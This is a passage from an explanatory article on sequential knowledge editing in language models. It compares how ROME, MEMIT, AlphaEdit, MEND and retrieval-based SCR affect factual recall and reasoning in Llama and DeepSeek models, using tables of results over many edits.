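In June 2026, Ren and colleagues proposed a different weak point, in the hidden states instead of the weights. Hidden states vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. If an edit shifts them by $c_k$ along direction $k$, the relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

where $n$ is the number of sampled hidden states and $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is their usual variation along that direction. A shift of a given size is therefore relatively larger in a weak direction. If successive edits all push the same way, the change grows in proportion to their number.

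This result follows from the definition of $R_k$, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether the model depends on the weak directions. Their measurements suggest that a high $R_k$ is not enough to cause collapse. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit edit raised $R_k$ above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions in most of the layers they measured, but such a model usually still works after one edit.

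Much of the hidden-state change measured at layer 30 may come from something other than the edits. The average change there was 9.00 for all three editors, and three different updates are unlikely to cause exactly the same change. At layer 31, the average was between 0.03 and 0.53. Larger $R_k$ values accompanied worse results over a series of ROME or MEMIT edits, but both would change with the number of edits even if neither caused the other.

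### Facts and reasoning after 10, 100 and 1,000 edits

The paper's editing tests are more informative. Ren and colleagues let Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generate freely and had a second model judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of zsRE edits for which the model answered correctly at the end of each series.

| Editor | 1 edit | 10 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
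| ROME | 80 | 73 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 75 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 80 | 74 | 69 |

The code fault probably doesn't explain ROME's rapid decline, because Llama 3's start marker normally prevents the fault. The model and the facts must also matter, since ROME made 107 ordinary CounterFact edits to Llama2-7B with almost no loss. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the Llama 3 model scored zero even when a retrieval system put the relevant facts in its prompt, so it had lost the ability to use information as well as the edits themselves.

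Ren and colleagues also edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. They tested it on five sets of mathematics problems and three broader tests: GPQA-Diamond, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro. The table gives average accuracy.

| Editor | Mathematics, 10 edits | Mathematics, 100 edits | Broader tests, 10 edits | Broader tests, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
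| Unedited | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| ROME | 50.7 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 53.9 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 52.9 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The broader tests are multiple-choice, so guessing would score above zero. A score of zero suggests that the model no longer wrote usable answers. AlphaEdit preserved the model's reasoning, at least up to 100 edits, but reasoning can also undo an edit. In one example, an edit changed the answer to a question about the father of Eteocles to Dagobert. The edited model began with "Dagobert?", then reasoned further and answered Clovis I.

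### Faulty code, the formula and shared weights

Making the keys consistent stopped single edits from ruining a model and ended ROME's sudden collapses in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so the code fault explains both problems. It can't explain MEMIT's collapse in the same way, because MEMIT's formula has no denominator that can get close to zero.

Most of MEMIT's damage appears to come from how it computes successive updates. In GPT-J, it stored 10,000 CounterFact facts in a single batch with 98.9% efficacy, so the weights had room for that many. But when Zhang and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts to the same model in batches of 100, efficacy was only 54.0%. Adding REVIVE, which changes only the updates, raised this to 97.6%.

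The loss of specificity is harder to avoid. Unedited GPT-J scored 83.5 on neighbouring subjects, compared with 73.7 after the single batch and 66.5 after the sequential edits with REVIVE. All these facts share the same matrices, which can keep only a limited number of keys apart. Each time a method protects an edit exactly, later edits have one fewer direction to use. AlphaEdit starts with fewer directions because $P$ excludes most common ones, which may have contributed to its collapse after 8,000 edits.

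Storing new facts outside the weights avoids this competition. Ren and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with SCR, a method that retrieves relevant text and adds it to the prompt. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the full zsRE dataset, SCR answered 84.4% of the edited questions correctly and AlphaEdit 69.5%. On questions about other facts, the unedited model scored 14.3%, SCR 16.0% and AlphaEdit 8.4%. But with 1,000 stored facts, SCR took about twice as long as the AlphaEdit model to answer each question.
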